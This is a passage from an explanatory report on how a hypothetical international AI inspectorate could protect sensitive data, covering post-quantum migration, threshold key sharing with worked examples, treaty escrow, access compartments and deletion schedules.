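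A sufficiently large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do some calculations far faster, could break most of the public-key methods in use today. AES-256 is much less exposed, because even a quantum computer would need roughly 2^128 steps to find a key. The archive in step 4 is therefore likely to stay secure longer than the messages that carried its data over the internet.

*Quantum Information Science And Its Implications For International Safeguards* (Gariazzo, Poczatek and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the encryption that the IAEA prescribes for its instruments and recommended near-term steps to protect past, present and future data. Past data is the hardest to protect, because re-encrypting the archive in Vienna does not protect copies that somebody recorded years ago. For an AI inspectorate, whistleblowers' names and data center plans would matter most, since both could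 stay sensitive for decades.

Signatures are less urgent in this respect, because a forger in 2040 cannot change an alarm that headquarters accepted in 2026. But the forger could produce a false record dated 2026, so the inspectorate should regularly publish a hash of its archive to show what was in it at the time.

### New standards and the attacks of 2026

Post-quantum cryptography, the replacement for vulnerable methods, runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardized ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on problems involving lattices, which are regular grids of points, in hundreds of dimensions. NIST has also standardized a signature method based only on hashes.

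HAWK, another lattice signature, was a candidate for a further standard and had survived two years of expert review. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not an expert in lattice cryptography, found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack cut the estimated work of finding the private key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Larger versions remained impractical to attack but would have needed keys twice as long to regain their intended strength. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it on July 29, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

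Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the review process worked. But if an inspectorate had installed it in sealed cameras early, it would have had to replace the smallest version immediately.

RSA, an older and widely used method, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into two primes, as 33 splits into 3 and 11. On September 19, 2026, Weis (2026, *RSA-896*) announced the factors of an 896-bit number, found with Claude's help. The previous record, 862 bits, was 16 days old, and the one before that, 829 bits, had stood since 2020 (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

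These records are weaker evidence of sudden failure than the attack on HAWK, because they came from running known methods more efficiently. Ordinary computers are still far from able to break 2,048-bit RSA keys, today's usual minimum. The records matter more for devices that stay in use for a long time. In *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, McPherrin (2026) used a desktop computer to break 512-bit keys that a web browser had trusted in 1999.

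Attackers can also forge signatures when encryption with the same method remains secure. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a forgery technique that is practical against 1,024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of longer keys in some uses. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's AI agents made such forgeries cheaper in November. Pictures from a camera with a 1,024-bit signing key could therefore remain private but be untrustworthy, because an attacker could forge the signatures.

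In November 2026 Anthropic shared a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems underlying the new post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concluded that the attack would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already impractical. CIRG expects improvements to the attack, but it is unclear whether they will ever threaten the actual standards. The group recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods.

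The older encryption methods have the more urgent problem. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. But they have moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Governments have set deadlines of 2035, according to Digital Watch's *Launch / Award Event #169 Report Launch*.

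An inspectorate can protect its data with more than one kind of mathematics. In a hybrid system, the device and headquarters agree on one secret with an older method and another with ML-KEM, then hash the two together to make the encryption key. A spy would have to break both methods to read the message. The device can also attach two signatures, and headquarters can require both to be valid.

### Replacing algorithms in sealed devices

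A web company can change its encryption with a software update, but an inspectorate's devices sit in sealed housings in other people's buildings. If technicians had to replace 1,400 cameras by hand at five per working day, the job would take more than a year, and until it was finished the inspectorate could not fully trust pictures from the cameras not yet replaced.

The devices should therefore accept new algorithms through updates. However, an attacker who can forge the inspectorate's signature on an update can take over the device. Requiring both an ordinary signature and a hash-based signature would protect against the failure of either. Headquarters also needs to set a date after which it rejects messages that use the old algorithm, or an attacker could keep using it.

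Making signature algorithms replaceable has drawbacks. An ML-DSA signature is at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common older type, which is a large addition for a battery-powered seal whose messages may be only 100 bytes long. Coram and colleagues point out that simple electronics are easier to inspect for hidden functions. Spare memory and updatable software therefore give the host more reason for concern. ML-DSA also allows many valid signatures for the same message, so it would reopen the hidden channel that Simmons described unless the host can verify the software that chooses the signature.

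### What encryption leaves visible

An eavesdropper can still see who sent an encrypted message, when it was sent and how large it is. If a seal transmits only when somebody opens a container, the eavesdropper learns of the opening without reading the message. At a data center, a sensor that sends more data when the chips are busy would reveal when a large training run started and stopped.

Sensors can hide their activity by sending messages of the same size at fixed times, with meaningless filler when there is nothing to report. At 1,000 bytes a minute each, 400 sensors would together send less than 600 megabytes a day, which is easily manageable. But the constant traffic would drain a battery-powered seal much faster, and hiding a video camera's activity this way would take far more data.

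The State Declarations Portal has a similar limit, because it handles the state's name, the official's identity, the date and a description alongside each encrypted file. The connection hides these from an eavesdropper, but an intruder on the portal's server could probably read them. An intruder who saw the description "corrected inventory" on a file sent two days after an inspection could infer that the inspectors had found a discrepancy. Officials should use neutral descriptions and put the explanation in the encrypted file.

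Encryption also cannot protect a file once an analyst has opened it, just as it could not have protected the delegates' unlocked drives in 2013. Keeping analysts' computers off the internet would make it harder for malware on them to send out the file's contents.

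## Splitting decryption keys among several parties

Anyone who controls an inspectorate's master key can read its whole encrypted archive, so governments have good reason to worry about who controls it. The inspectorate can instead split the decryption key into shares, give them to different parties, and set a threshold for how many holders must act together to use the key. In a 2-of-3 scheme, any two of the three holders can open a file, but none can open it alone.

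Cutting a decryption key into pieces would be a poor way to share it among several parties. If five people each held a fifth of a 256-bit key, a thief with four of the pieces would have only about 51 bits left to guess, and a few fast computers could guess those in days.

### Shamir's method

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while any number of lines pass through a single point.

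In a small example, the secret is 42 and all arithmetic is modulo 97, which means that numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. The person who splits the secret, called the dealer, picks a random slope, here 17. This gives the line f(x) = 42 + 17x, which has the value 42 at x = 0. The shares are the next three points:

- Holder 1 gets f(1) = 59.
- Holder 2 gets f(2) = 76.
- Holder 3 gets f(3) = 93.

Any two holders can work out the secret. The line rises by 17 between the points of holders 1 and 2, so they subtract 17 from 59 to get 42. Holders 2 and 3 find the same slope and subtract 17 twice from 76 to get 42. Holders 1 and 3 find a rise of 34 over two steps, which is again 17 per step.

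One share gives its holder no information about the secret. Holder 1 knows only that the secret plus the slope is 59 modulo 97. If the slope is 17, the secret is 42, and if the slope is 60, the secret is 96. Each of the 97 possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and the dealer picked the slope at random, so all the secrets are equally likely and more computing power would not help holder 1 narrow them down.

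The wraparound is essential because, with ordinary whole numbers, holder 2 could tell that the secret is even, since the secret plus twice the slope would equal 76. Modulo 97, the secret could also be odd. For example, it could be 43 with a slope of 65, because 43 + 130 = 173 and 173 − 97 = 76.

For a real 256-bit key, the dealer uses a prime slightly larger than 2^256 instead of 97, and each share is about as long as the key. For a threshold of three, the dealer replaces the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

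The basic method does not protect against false shares. If holder 2 submits 77 instead of 76, combining it with holder 1's share gives 41, which is the wrong key. Adding holder 3's share reveals that one of the shares is wrong, but not which one. A state could sabotage decryption this way while appearing to cooperate. To prevent this, the dealer in verifiable secret sharing publishes extra information that lets everyone check a share without learning the secret.

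### Decrypting without assembling the key

With Shamir's basic method, the whole key is in one place when the dealer splits it and again when the holders combine their shares. Malware on the computer that combines the shares could copy the key and use it to open other files.

Threshold decryption avoids this. Each holder applies their share to the encrypted file and sends only the result to the computer. In a toy version, decrypting a number means multiplying it by the key modulo 97. If the encrypted number is 5, the whole key would give 42 × 5 = 210, which is 16 modulo 97. Instead, holder 1 calculates 59 × 5, which is 4 modulo 97, and holder 2 calculates 76 × 5, which is 89. The key is twice the first share minus the second (2 × 59 − 76 = 42), so the computer combines the partial results in the same way: 2 × 4 − 89 = −81, and adding 97 gives 16. The computer gets the answer without ever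 having the key. In this toy version it could work out holder 1's share from the 4, so real methods use calculations that nobody can practically reverse.

The holders can also create the shares without a dealer. Each holder picks a random line and sends every other holder one point on it. Each holder then adds up the points they have. The sums are shares of a key that nobody has seen. The holders publish the matching public key, which cameras and sensors can use to encrypt their data.

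The drawback of threshold decryption is that it depends on public-key cryptography, and a thief who can break the encryption does not need any shares. On December 3, 2026, NIST (2026) urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods, starting with high-risk systems. The day before, the US government had announced the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had reported to it.

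Decryption keys for post-quantum methods are harder to split. In a summary posted by the International Association for Cryptologic Research in September 2025 (IACR, 2025), Cini, Lai and Woo wrote that every existing lattice-based threshold encryption scheme has at least one drawback, such as partial results that grow quickly with the number of key holders, or security proofs that cover only weaker attackers.

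Shamir's basic method does not have this problem, because too few shares reveal nothing about the key, however much computing power an attacker has. For data that will stay sensitive for decades, such as the names of whistleblowers, an inspectorate might therefore prefer to split an ordinary AES-256 key, deliver the shares by hand and combine them on a guarded, offline machine. It would accept some risk of malware in exchange for protection against a mathematical breakthrough.

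### How many shares to require

A high threshold makes theft harder, but it also makes it more likely that the holders cannot open a file when they need to. In the table below, each holder has a 10 percent chance of having their share stolen and a 5 percent chance of being unavailable, for example because they have lost the share. All these events are independent, and the percentages are illustrative.

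| Scheme | Chance of theft | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 5% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 0.12% |

With a 3-of-3 split, a thief has to compromise all three holders, which has a probability of 0.1 percent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But a single missing holder blocks the key, and the chance that all three are available is only 85.7 percent (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). With a 2-of-3 split, a thief can succeed by compromising any one of the three possible pairs but not the third holder (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7 percent), or by compromising all three holders (0.1 percent), for a total probability of 2.8 percent.

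The 3-of-5 scheme is better than 2-of-3 in both respects, but the inspectorate has to find, equip and train two more holders.

If these are the chances for one year, then after ten years each holder would have a 65 percent chance of having lost control of their share at some point. A thief who had collected shares throughout that time would have a 72 percent chance of being able to open a 2-of-3 archive.

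Holders can prevent this slow collection by renewing their shares without changing the key. In the example modulo 97, they take a random line through zero, such as 30x, and add its values to their shares. Holder 1 adds 30 and gets 89, holder 2 adds 60 and gets 39, and holder 3 adds 90 and gets 86. The new shares still give the key, 42 (2 × 89 − 39 = 139, which is 42 modulo 97). But a thief who stole 59 from holder 1 before the renewal and 39 from holder 2 after it would calculate 79, which is not the key.

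Renewing the shares yearly lowers the ten-year risk of theft from 72 to about 25 percent, and renewing them monthly lowers it to about 3 percent. This assumes that the thief loses access to a holder's computer before the next renewal, since an intruder who still has access gets the new share too. The holders also have to delete their old shares.

### Holders who fail together

The table overstates the benefit of adding holders because real holders are not independent. All five might use the same software to store their shares. If an attacker has a 2 percent chance of finding a flaw that opens every copy of that software, the risk of theft in the 3-of-5 scheme rises from 0.86 to about 2.8 percent, and adding holders cannot bring it below 2 percent. The holders could use software from different suppliers. This would cost more and create more places for mistakes, but it would still be worthwhile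 because an attacker would need three separate flaws instead of one.

Alliances have a similar effect. If three of the five holders are close allies that share intelligence and usually vote together, whoever persuades or compromises the alliance can open the archive. In the extreme case, where the three are always persuaded or compromised together, the risk is 10 percent, the same as for a single holder.

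Availability can fail in the same way. Several governments might withdraw their cooperation during the same crisis, when the inspectorate is most likely to need the data.

### The 2025 election of the cryptographers

In 2025, after about a month of voting, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not count the votes in its election because one of three trustees had irretrievably lost their private key. The election was for seven positions, according to heise online's *WTF*, and used an online voting system called Helios. Each trustee held part of the key to the results, and Helios needed all three parts. The society wanted to make sure that no two trustees could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes, according to its statement, reposted in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025).

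*IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) names the trustee as Moti Yung. Yung is a leading expert on this subject and proposed the renewal of shares with Rafail Ostrovsky in 1991, so the problem was not ignorance of the mathematics. According to a New York Times passage quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's post, Ben Adida, who wrote Helios, said that errors had been rare in the society's elections, but that managing secret keys was the hardest part "even among the world's best cryptographers".

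The society reran the election from November 21 to December 20, this time with a 2-of-3 threshold, NDTV reported. Yung resigned as trustee, and the society promised clearer written procedures, according to the journalist Graham Turner. Readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that two trustees could now collude, which the original rule was supposed to prevent. One of them, the reader who had quoted Adida, recommended a 3-of-5 threshold, which would allow decryption even if two keys were lost but prevent two dishonest trustees from decrypting alone.

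The cryptographers could ask their members to vote again, but an inspectorate cannot collect last month's sensor data again. The inspectorate should therefore test the shares regularly, for example by having all the holders decrypt a harmless file every month. If one holder in a 2-of-3 scheme has lost their share, the other two can make a replacement because their two points determine the line. In a 3-of-3 scheme, the test would only reveal that the existing data could no longer be decrypted.

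### Escrow for treaty declarations

A split key requires the inspected state to let its data leave the country, at least in encrypted form. Researchers have proposed a method without this requirement for very sensitive declarations. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) explored it for warhead inventories, and *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applied it to North Korea.

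The United States had asked North Korea for a complete list of its nuclear sites and weapons early in the negotiations. To North Korea, this would have been a list of targets if the negotiations collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the complete list at the start but reveal it one site at a time.

Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over a map of North Korea, with points roughly a mile apart. This gives 151,200 points, of which they expect only 100 to 200 to have a site to declare. North Korea would write an entry for each point, stating what is there or that nothing is, and combine the hashes of all the entries into a hash tree. It would publish only the root, which a diplomat could bring to the talks on a piece of paper.

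Each site's entry has two levels. The first contains the type of facility, its coordinates and its status. It also contains a random number from North Korea, which prevents guessing, and one from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea did not write the entry before receiving their number. The second level gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. At first North Korea reveals only the hash of the second level, so it can admit that a site is a weapons store well before revealing what is inside.

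Shortly before each inspection, North Korea opens the entry for that site, and the inspectors check whether it is true. If the talks collapse after ten sites, the United States will have learned about only those ten from the escrow.

The escrow also helps find sites that North Korea left out. If American satellites spot something suspicious, the United States sends the coordinates and North Korea opens the entry for that point. If the entry lists a site, the two sides plan a later inspection. If it lists nothing, inspectors have to visit the place to check. North Korea cannot add the site to the list after receiving the coordinates, so it takes a risk with every site it omits.

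The two sides would probably disagree about the order of inspections. If 15 of 150 entries were false and inspectors visited 20 sites at random, they would have about a 90 percent chance of checking at least one false entry. If North Korea chose the order, it could leave all 15 until last. In a later proposal for showing that missile silos are empty, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2025) suggests selecting the silos with publicly available random number generators. A state could also prove some facts without opening any entries. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a "Warhead Passport" that uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a state is within treaty limits.

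The main weakness of the escrow is that only the declaring state can open the entries. If North Korea refuses, the other side has only a number far too short to contain the list, and no majority of governments can extract anything from it. This also makes the escrow very secure, because there is no encrypted copy abroad for a future codebreaker to work on. An encrypted copy with a split key can still be opened if the state refuses, but it can also leak if someone steals enough shares of the key. The escrow is therefore better for secrets whose leak would be catastrophic, and the split key is better for evidence that the inspected state might want to destroy.

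### Possible holders for AI inspection data

No AI inspectorate exists, so the arrangement below is an inference from these methods. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would also have to change, because it would give the United States and China everything the inspectorate receives, and splitting a key serves no purpose when both countries can already read the data.

Splitting decryption keys among several parties suits archives that analysts rarely open, such as raw sensor readings, old building plans and the training snapshots that operators keep under seal. It would be impractical for data that the inspectorate needs every day, such as alarms.

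For data centers in China, there are four obvious candidates to hold a share:

- The inspectorate needs the data to investigate, but its staff would include citizens of both powers, and some of them may be spies.
- China, the inspected state, may refuse to open anything embarrassing.
- The United States, the rival state, would probably agree to almost every request, so its consent is little evidence that a request is justified.
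- A neutral state such as Switzerland has less to gain from the data. But both powers could put pressure on it, and it may have fewer people to defend its share against their hackers.

With a 3-of-4 threshold, the other three parties could open a file against China's wishes, but only if they all took part. If the share held in Switzerland were lost, China would have a veto. Adding a second neutral state, perhaps Brazil, would reduce this risk.

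The table compares three thresholds under more pessimistic assumptions than before. In the middle column, the United States has its own share and a 10 percent chance of stealing each of the others. In the last column, China refuses to take part, and each of the other holders has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable.

| Scheme | United States steals enough shares | Others cannot open the file without China |
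|---|---|---|
| 3-of-4 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.4% | 18.5% |

The risk of theft in the 3-of-5 scheme is six times higher than in the earlier table because the thief is one of the holders. Still, 3-of-5 looks like the best choice for evidence, because the inspectorate will need the evidence most when China objects. Frequent renewal can lower the risk of theft, but not the risk that a holder refuses to help decrypt.

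### When the holders would open a file

The inspectorate should use a separate data key for each site and day. With 40 data centers this makes 14,600 keys a year, and the holders can open one day at one site without exposing anything else. An opening might go like this:

1. The sensors at a Chinese data center cannot account for some of the computing on March 3, and the gap is larger than the agreed margin.
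2. The inspectorate asks China for an explanation and does not get a convincing one within two days.
3. It sends all five holders a signed request that names the site, the date, the reason and the analysts who will read the data.
4. Each holder compares the request with the rules of the agreement and sends either a partial decryption or a written refusal.
5. Once three partial decryptions have arrived, a machine that both sides have checked recovers the key for that day. The analysts read the data on this machine, and every holder gets a record of the opening.

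Other triggers could include a blocked inspection, a whistleblower's report with supporting evidence, or a request from China to clear itself of an accusation. The inspectorate could also open a few files at random each year, partly to check that they contain what they should. Until someone opens an encrypted building plan, nobody can tell it from random characters. If a company had submitted 40 files and 10 were garbage, opening five at random would have about a 78 percent chance of turning up at least one of the garbage files. Sensor readings are less of a problem, because the inspectorate's own devices encrypt them.

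Software could release the shares automatically if the trigger were a sensor reading crossing a limit, but it cannot judge whether a whistleblower is credible or an excuse is plausible. *Smart treaties* (2025), a study of treaties written as self-executing programs, similarly concludes that automated enforcement is hardly possible and that the parties would need a trusted third party to arbitrate.

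Key holders need time to decide whether to open the archive, especially if each has to consult its government. A large cluster could reach the draft treaty's limit in less than six hours, so the training run would usually be over before the archive could show what had happened.

### A veto for the inspected state

The scheme above gives China a share but no veto. A veto is easy to add. If the key is 42, China could hold the number 20, and the other holders could split the remaining 22 among themselves with Shamir's method. Even if all of them agreed, they would still need China's 20 to recover the key.

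The main argument for a veto is that a state will allow inspectors to record much more if nobody can read the recordings without its consent. A veto protects the state even if its rival has infiltrated the inspectorate and bribed both neutral holders. The inspected state also has the strongest interest in guarding its share. A veto is less damaging than giving the state full custody, because the state could not erase the evidence, as Iran threatened to do with the camera recordings. A later government might agree to open the encrypted copy, as Syria's new government did when it handed over the old regime's chemical weapons documents.

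The argument against a veto is that it would let the suspect decide whether investigators may see the evidence. A state that had broken the agreement would refuse when the data mattered, and one that had kept it could still demand concessions in return for consent, as Iran did. The agreement could treat refusal as a violation, but the state could say it had lost its part of the key. This excuse would be hard to dismiss after the cryptographers' election. Monthly tests would make it less believable, though a state could still say it had lost its part since the last test.

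The veto is harder to justify for evidence of a violation, such as sensor readings and logs of what the chips were doing. If the inspectorate cannot decrypt these in a dispute, it gains little by keeping them. A veto makes more sense for model weights and training code, where a leak would be very damaging and the inspectorate can do most of its checks on site. Without a veto, the operator might refuse to let even an encrypted copy leave the building.

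One compromise is to replace China's veto over decryption with a power to delay it. China would deposit a backup of its part of the key, split between the two neutral states, and they could use it only after a review panel had rejected China's objection. But the neutral states would have to be trusted to follow this rule, since the cryptography would not prevent them from using the backup early.

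### Misuse by the holders

A split key controls who can open a file, but like any encryption, it does not protect the file once an analyst has opened it. Renewing the key shares afterward does not protect the opened file either.

A split key also cannot stop a majority of the holders from acting in bad faith. If three of the five holders want the building plans of every Chinese data center so that one of them can plan an attack, they can file a request with a plausible reason and approve it themselves. China would see the request and could protest, but the decryption would still work. If the holders skipped the request, China might not find out.

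Cryptographers have proposed also requiring a fixed amount of computing to recover each key, so that the authorities could open a few files but not thousands. This would work badly here because the holders include the countries with the most AI chips. If each key took 1,000 chip-days, an inspectorate with 100 chips would need ten days to open one file, while a government with 100,000 chips would need less than 15 minutes.

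The surest protection against a future majority is to delete shares that the inspectorate no longer needs. In a 3-of-5 scheme, if three holders destroy their shares for 2026, the other two can never open that year's data. Deleting shares is much easier than finding and erasing every copy of an archive, but no holder can prove that it kept no copy of its share.

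## Dividing access inside the inspectorate

Split keys suit archives that analysts rarely open. For files that staff need every day, the inspectorate can instead limit how much any one employee or intruder can reach by dividing the data into compartments. Each compartment is a separate store with its own keys and a short list of people allowed in.

### How a compartment works

No AI inspectorate exists, so this example combines the OPCW's rules with ordinary security practice. Suppose inspectors are about to visit a data center in Texas.

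1. The registry gives the data center a code name, Heron, which staff use in file names, calendars and messages. The list that matches code names to places sits in a compartment of its own.
2. Heron's records go into a separate store, encrypted with a key that opens nothing else.
3. Two inspectors and an analyst receive accounts for the Heron store. The accounts start the day before the visit and expire two weeks after it, so a password stolen the following summer is useless. A similar restriction limited the 2016 anti-doping theft, when the hackers' administrator password opened only the accounts for the Rio Games.
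4. The team works on a network with no connection to email or the internet, so nobody can casually send a colleague a summary.
5. To export a file, for example for a report to governments, the analyst files a request, and a second employee reads the file and approves or refuses. The system picks the second employee at random, because a spy would otherwise pick an accomplice. If one employee in 100 were a spy, both members of a random pair would be spies about once in 10,000 pairs.

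The last step, approving exports, works only if exports are rare, since someone who has to approve 50 files a day will soon stop reading them. Requiring approval might have stopped the USB drive in the Douma case. But if approval takes two days, an impatient analyst may photograph the screen instead.

Code names also give only limited protection. Anyone who reads that Heron has 100,000 chips and takes its cooling water from a lake can probably find the site on a satellite image. The code name mainly hides the site's identity from people who see only a file name or a single sensor reading.

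Backups and administrator accounts can defeat the division of access. If technicians copy every store onto one drive each night and encrypt it with a single key, a thief with that drive and key can read everything. An administrator who can reset any password can enter any compartment. Technicians should therefore encrypt each store's backup with that store's own key, and adding a person to an access list should require two administrators acting together.

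### Rules at the OPCW and the IAEA

The OPCW's written rules already provide for much of this. Rank alone does not entitle anyone to see a confidential document. Each job description specifies which information the employee needs, and access to Highly Protected information requires written authorization case by case. The secretariat keeps a register of the employees who regularly see confidential information about each state, and it should record who opened which document and when. To copy a Highly Protected document, an employee needs the recorded consent of an authorized senior colleague, unless a standing order covers the case. Each copy gets a number, and a clerk files or destroys the spare ones. An internal oversight office, separate from the staff who run the system, audits it.

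The IAEA's basic rule forbids staff to disclose confidential information except to the Director General and to colleagues whom the Director General has authorized because of their duties (IAEA, 2026). This leaves decisions about who gets access almost entirely to the Director General's judgment.

The IAEA's handling of samples shows how a compartment works in practice. Inspectors wipe surfaces in a nuclear plant with cotton cloths, on which the agency can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material, according to an IAEA article on environmental sampling. The cloths arrive at the agency's laboratory near Vienna in anonymous bar-coded containers with only a list of the analyses to perform, according to an IAEA description of its laboratories. The agency then sends some samples to partner laboratories in countries including Russia and the United States. Before doing so, it removes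 the name of the country and the place of collection from the label and mixes in control samples without identifying them as controls.

A laboratory that wanted to protect a friendly government would therefore not know which results to falsify, and might falsify a control sample and get caught. But the result itself can reveal the source, since a chemist who finds uranium enriched to 60 percent will probably think of Iran.

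The OPCW requires its designated laboratories to sign secrecy agreements. After the analysis, the laboratories destroy or return the samples, and there are procedures for informing the inspected state. An AI inspectorate could similarly send sensor readings to outside laboratories, identified only by codes. Codes would work badly for a whole AI model, because prompting it will often reveal its maker.

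### Intelligence from governments and whistleblowers

An AI inspectorate would also receive secrets from governments that are not under inspection, such as a spy's report of hidden chips. In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, a special division would receive and protect this intelligence. The inspectorate could disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, and an unauthorized disclosure would violate the treaty. Scher and colleagues also suggest borrowing the compartments that intelligence agencies use and their "third party rule", which forbids an agency from passing on a secret without permission from the agency that supplied it.

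These protections conflict with the clause that gives the United States and China everything the inspectorate receives. If Britain had a report from an agent inside a Chinese company, it would probably not submit it, because the inspectorate would have to forward it to Beijing. Read literally, the clause would even give Beijing the names of Chinese whistleblowers.

*Article X*, another version of the draft, appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing for such a treaty. It has similar protections but no clause on unfiltered sharing, which makes it the better basis for compartments. The two powers would have to accept some findings without seeing the evidence, though, and neither is likely to welcome that. The inspectorate could tell them what a source had reported and how reliable it judged the source to be, without revealing the source's identity.

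### How much compartments would save

Suppose an inspectorate has records on 200 facilities, and any one data store has a 2 percent chance of a breach each year. If all the records are in one store, records on an average of 4 facilities are exposed each year (0.02 × 200), but every breach exposes the records on all 200.

If the inspectorate divides the records into 20 independent stores of ten, the average loss is still four records a year (20 × 0.02 × 10). The chance that no store is breached in a year is 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent, so the chance of at least one breach rises to 33 percent. But each breach exposes only ten records, and the chance of two or more breaches in the same year is about 6 percent.

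| Arrangement | Chance of any breach in a year | Average yearly loss | Loss from one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store of 200 | 2% | 4 records | 200 |
| 20 stores of ten | 33% | 4 records | 10 |
| 20 stores, each with a 1% risk | 18% | 2 records | 10 |
| 20 stores with a 1% risk each, plus a 1% risk of a flaw that opens all of them | 19% | 4 records | 10, or 200 through the shared flaw |

Compartments therefore limit the worst case. They lower the average only if each store is also harder to enter, as in the third row. The last row is probably closest to reality, because an inspectorate is likely to run all its stores on the same software. Compartments would then halve the risk of losing everything, from 2 percent to 1 percent.

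Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on which losses do the most harm. The full set of data center records is far more than 20 times as valuable to a military planner as a set of ten, because it shows a country's total computing power. This favors compartments. But if governments lose confidence after any breach, however small, the single store looks better, because it would have one breach every 50 years on average, while the 20 stores together would have one about every three years. An inspectorate that introduces compartments should warn its members to expect more frequent but smaller losses.

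Compartments are more clearly useful against disloyal employees, because they limit how many people can read each file. Iran counted 125 inspectors in the IAEA's Iran office. If all of them could open a file and each had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 12 percent. With five readers, it would be about 0.5 percent.

### What analysts would miss

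Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips at each of two data centers but has hidden 2,000 of the 20,000 elsewhere. On Monday, inspectors count 10,000 chips at the first site. That night, the company trucks 2,000 of them to the second site, which has only 8,000, and on Wednesday inspectors count 10,000 there too. An analyst allowed to read only one site's file sees nothing wrong, but someone who compares the serial numbers in both files finds 2,000 chips listed twice.

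Nuclear analysts rely heavily on such comparisons. In a report to its Board, the IAEA (2014) described matching shippers' records of nuclear material with receivers' records, including across borders. At the time it received around 700,000 accounting entries a year. It also compared countries' declared stocks of depleted uranium with a database of radiotherapy centers, because some medical equipment uses the metal as shielding.

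The same report describes one way a state might obtain plutonium for a bomb. The state takes uranium from a declared conversion plant, makes it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiates them in a declared research reactor, and extracts the plutonium at another secret site. An analyst who could see only the reactor's file would have to notice the irradiation without knowing that uranium was missing from the conversion plant.

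One remedy is a query that searches several stores but returns only the matches. It would suit the IAEA's comparisons, and the mathematics is well established. In a toy version, all arithmetic is modulo 23. The first store's computer has the secret number 3, and the second store's computer has the secret number 7. Both stores list a chip with serial number 5.

- The first computer raises 5 to the third power, which gives 10, and sends this to the second. The second raises 10 to the seventh power and gets 14.
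- The second computer raises 5 to the seventh power, which gives 17, and sends this to the first. The first raises 17 to the third power and also gets 14.

The two results agree, so both stores list the same chip. A chip with serial number 6 would give 4, which does not match. Real systems use very large numbers, so neither computer can work out the serial numbers that appear only on the other's list. The analyst learns only that 2,000 chips appear on both lists, and can then ask for access to those entries.

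A dishonest analyst could learn the other store's whole list by submitting every possible serial number to such a query. The system should therefore accept only lists that inspectors have signed. Queries also find only the connections that someone thought to look for in advance. A person who reads both files might notice that the same engineer signed both logs, or that both sites ordered the same unusual pump, but no one would have programmed a query for that.

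The inspectorate could also divide its data by subject. The draft treaty has separate divisions for tracking chips and for controlling research, and the chip trackers don't need to see training code. They could compare the serial numbers from every site without any cryptography, but an intruder who got into their data would learn the location of every declared chip.

Some people will still have to see the overall picture. A small team could read summaries from all the compartments that leave out building plans and code, and request more detail when something looked odd. The OPCW recognizes in its policy that combining information can make it more sensitive than the original sources, so this team would need the best protection. It would also be the main target for foreign intelligence services trying to place someone inside the inspectorate.

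### What to delete and when

Deletion reduces the average loss as well as the worst one. If an inspectorate adds 200 records a year and never deletes any, it has 4,000 after 20 years. With a 2 percent annual risk of losing them all, the average loss is then 80 records a year. If it deletes each record after five years, it never has more than 1,000, and the average loss is at most 20 a year.

The OPCW requires inspectors to return confidential information that is irrelevant to the convention, or destroy it under the inspected state's supervision. Its policy provides for occasional reviews of relevant information, partly to reduce the archive, but sets no general deletion date. The following schedule for an AI inspectorate is only a suggestion.

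| Data | When to delete it | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Details irrelevant to the agreement | Before the inspectors leave the site | Nothing |
| Building plans | After the visit, with the original left at the site | A hash of the plan |
| Descriptions of security weaknesses | When the operator has repaired them | The date and type of weakness |
| Sensor readings and training logs | After five years, unless a dispute is open | The verdict and a hash |
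| Names of whistleblowers | When nobody needs to contact or protect them | The statement without the name |

An inspectorate can offer good evidence that it has deleted something, but it cannot fully prove it, because it cannot show that no other copy exists. OPCW procedures provide for witnesses and a register of what staff have destroyed. If the data is encrypted, the inspectorate need only destroy the store's key, even if forgotten backups remain. Representatives of the inspected party could watch a technician erase the key from a tamper-resistant box that never releases it. They could also read the export log, which would list any decrypted copies that had left the store legitimately, but not photographs of a screen.

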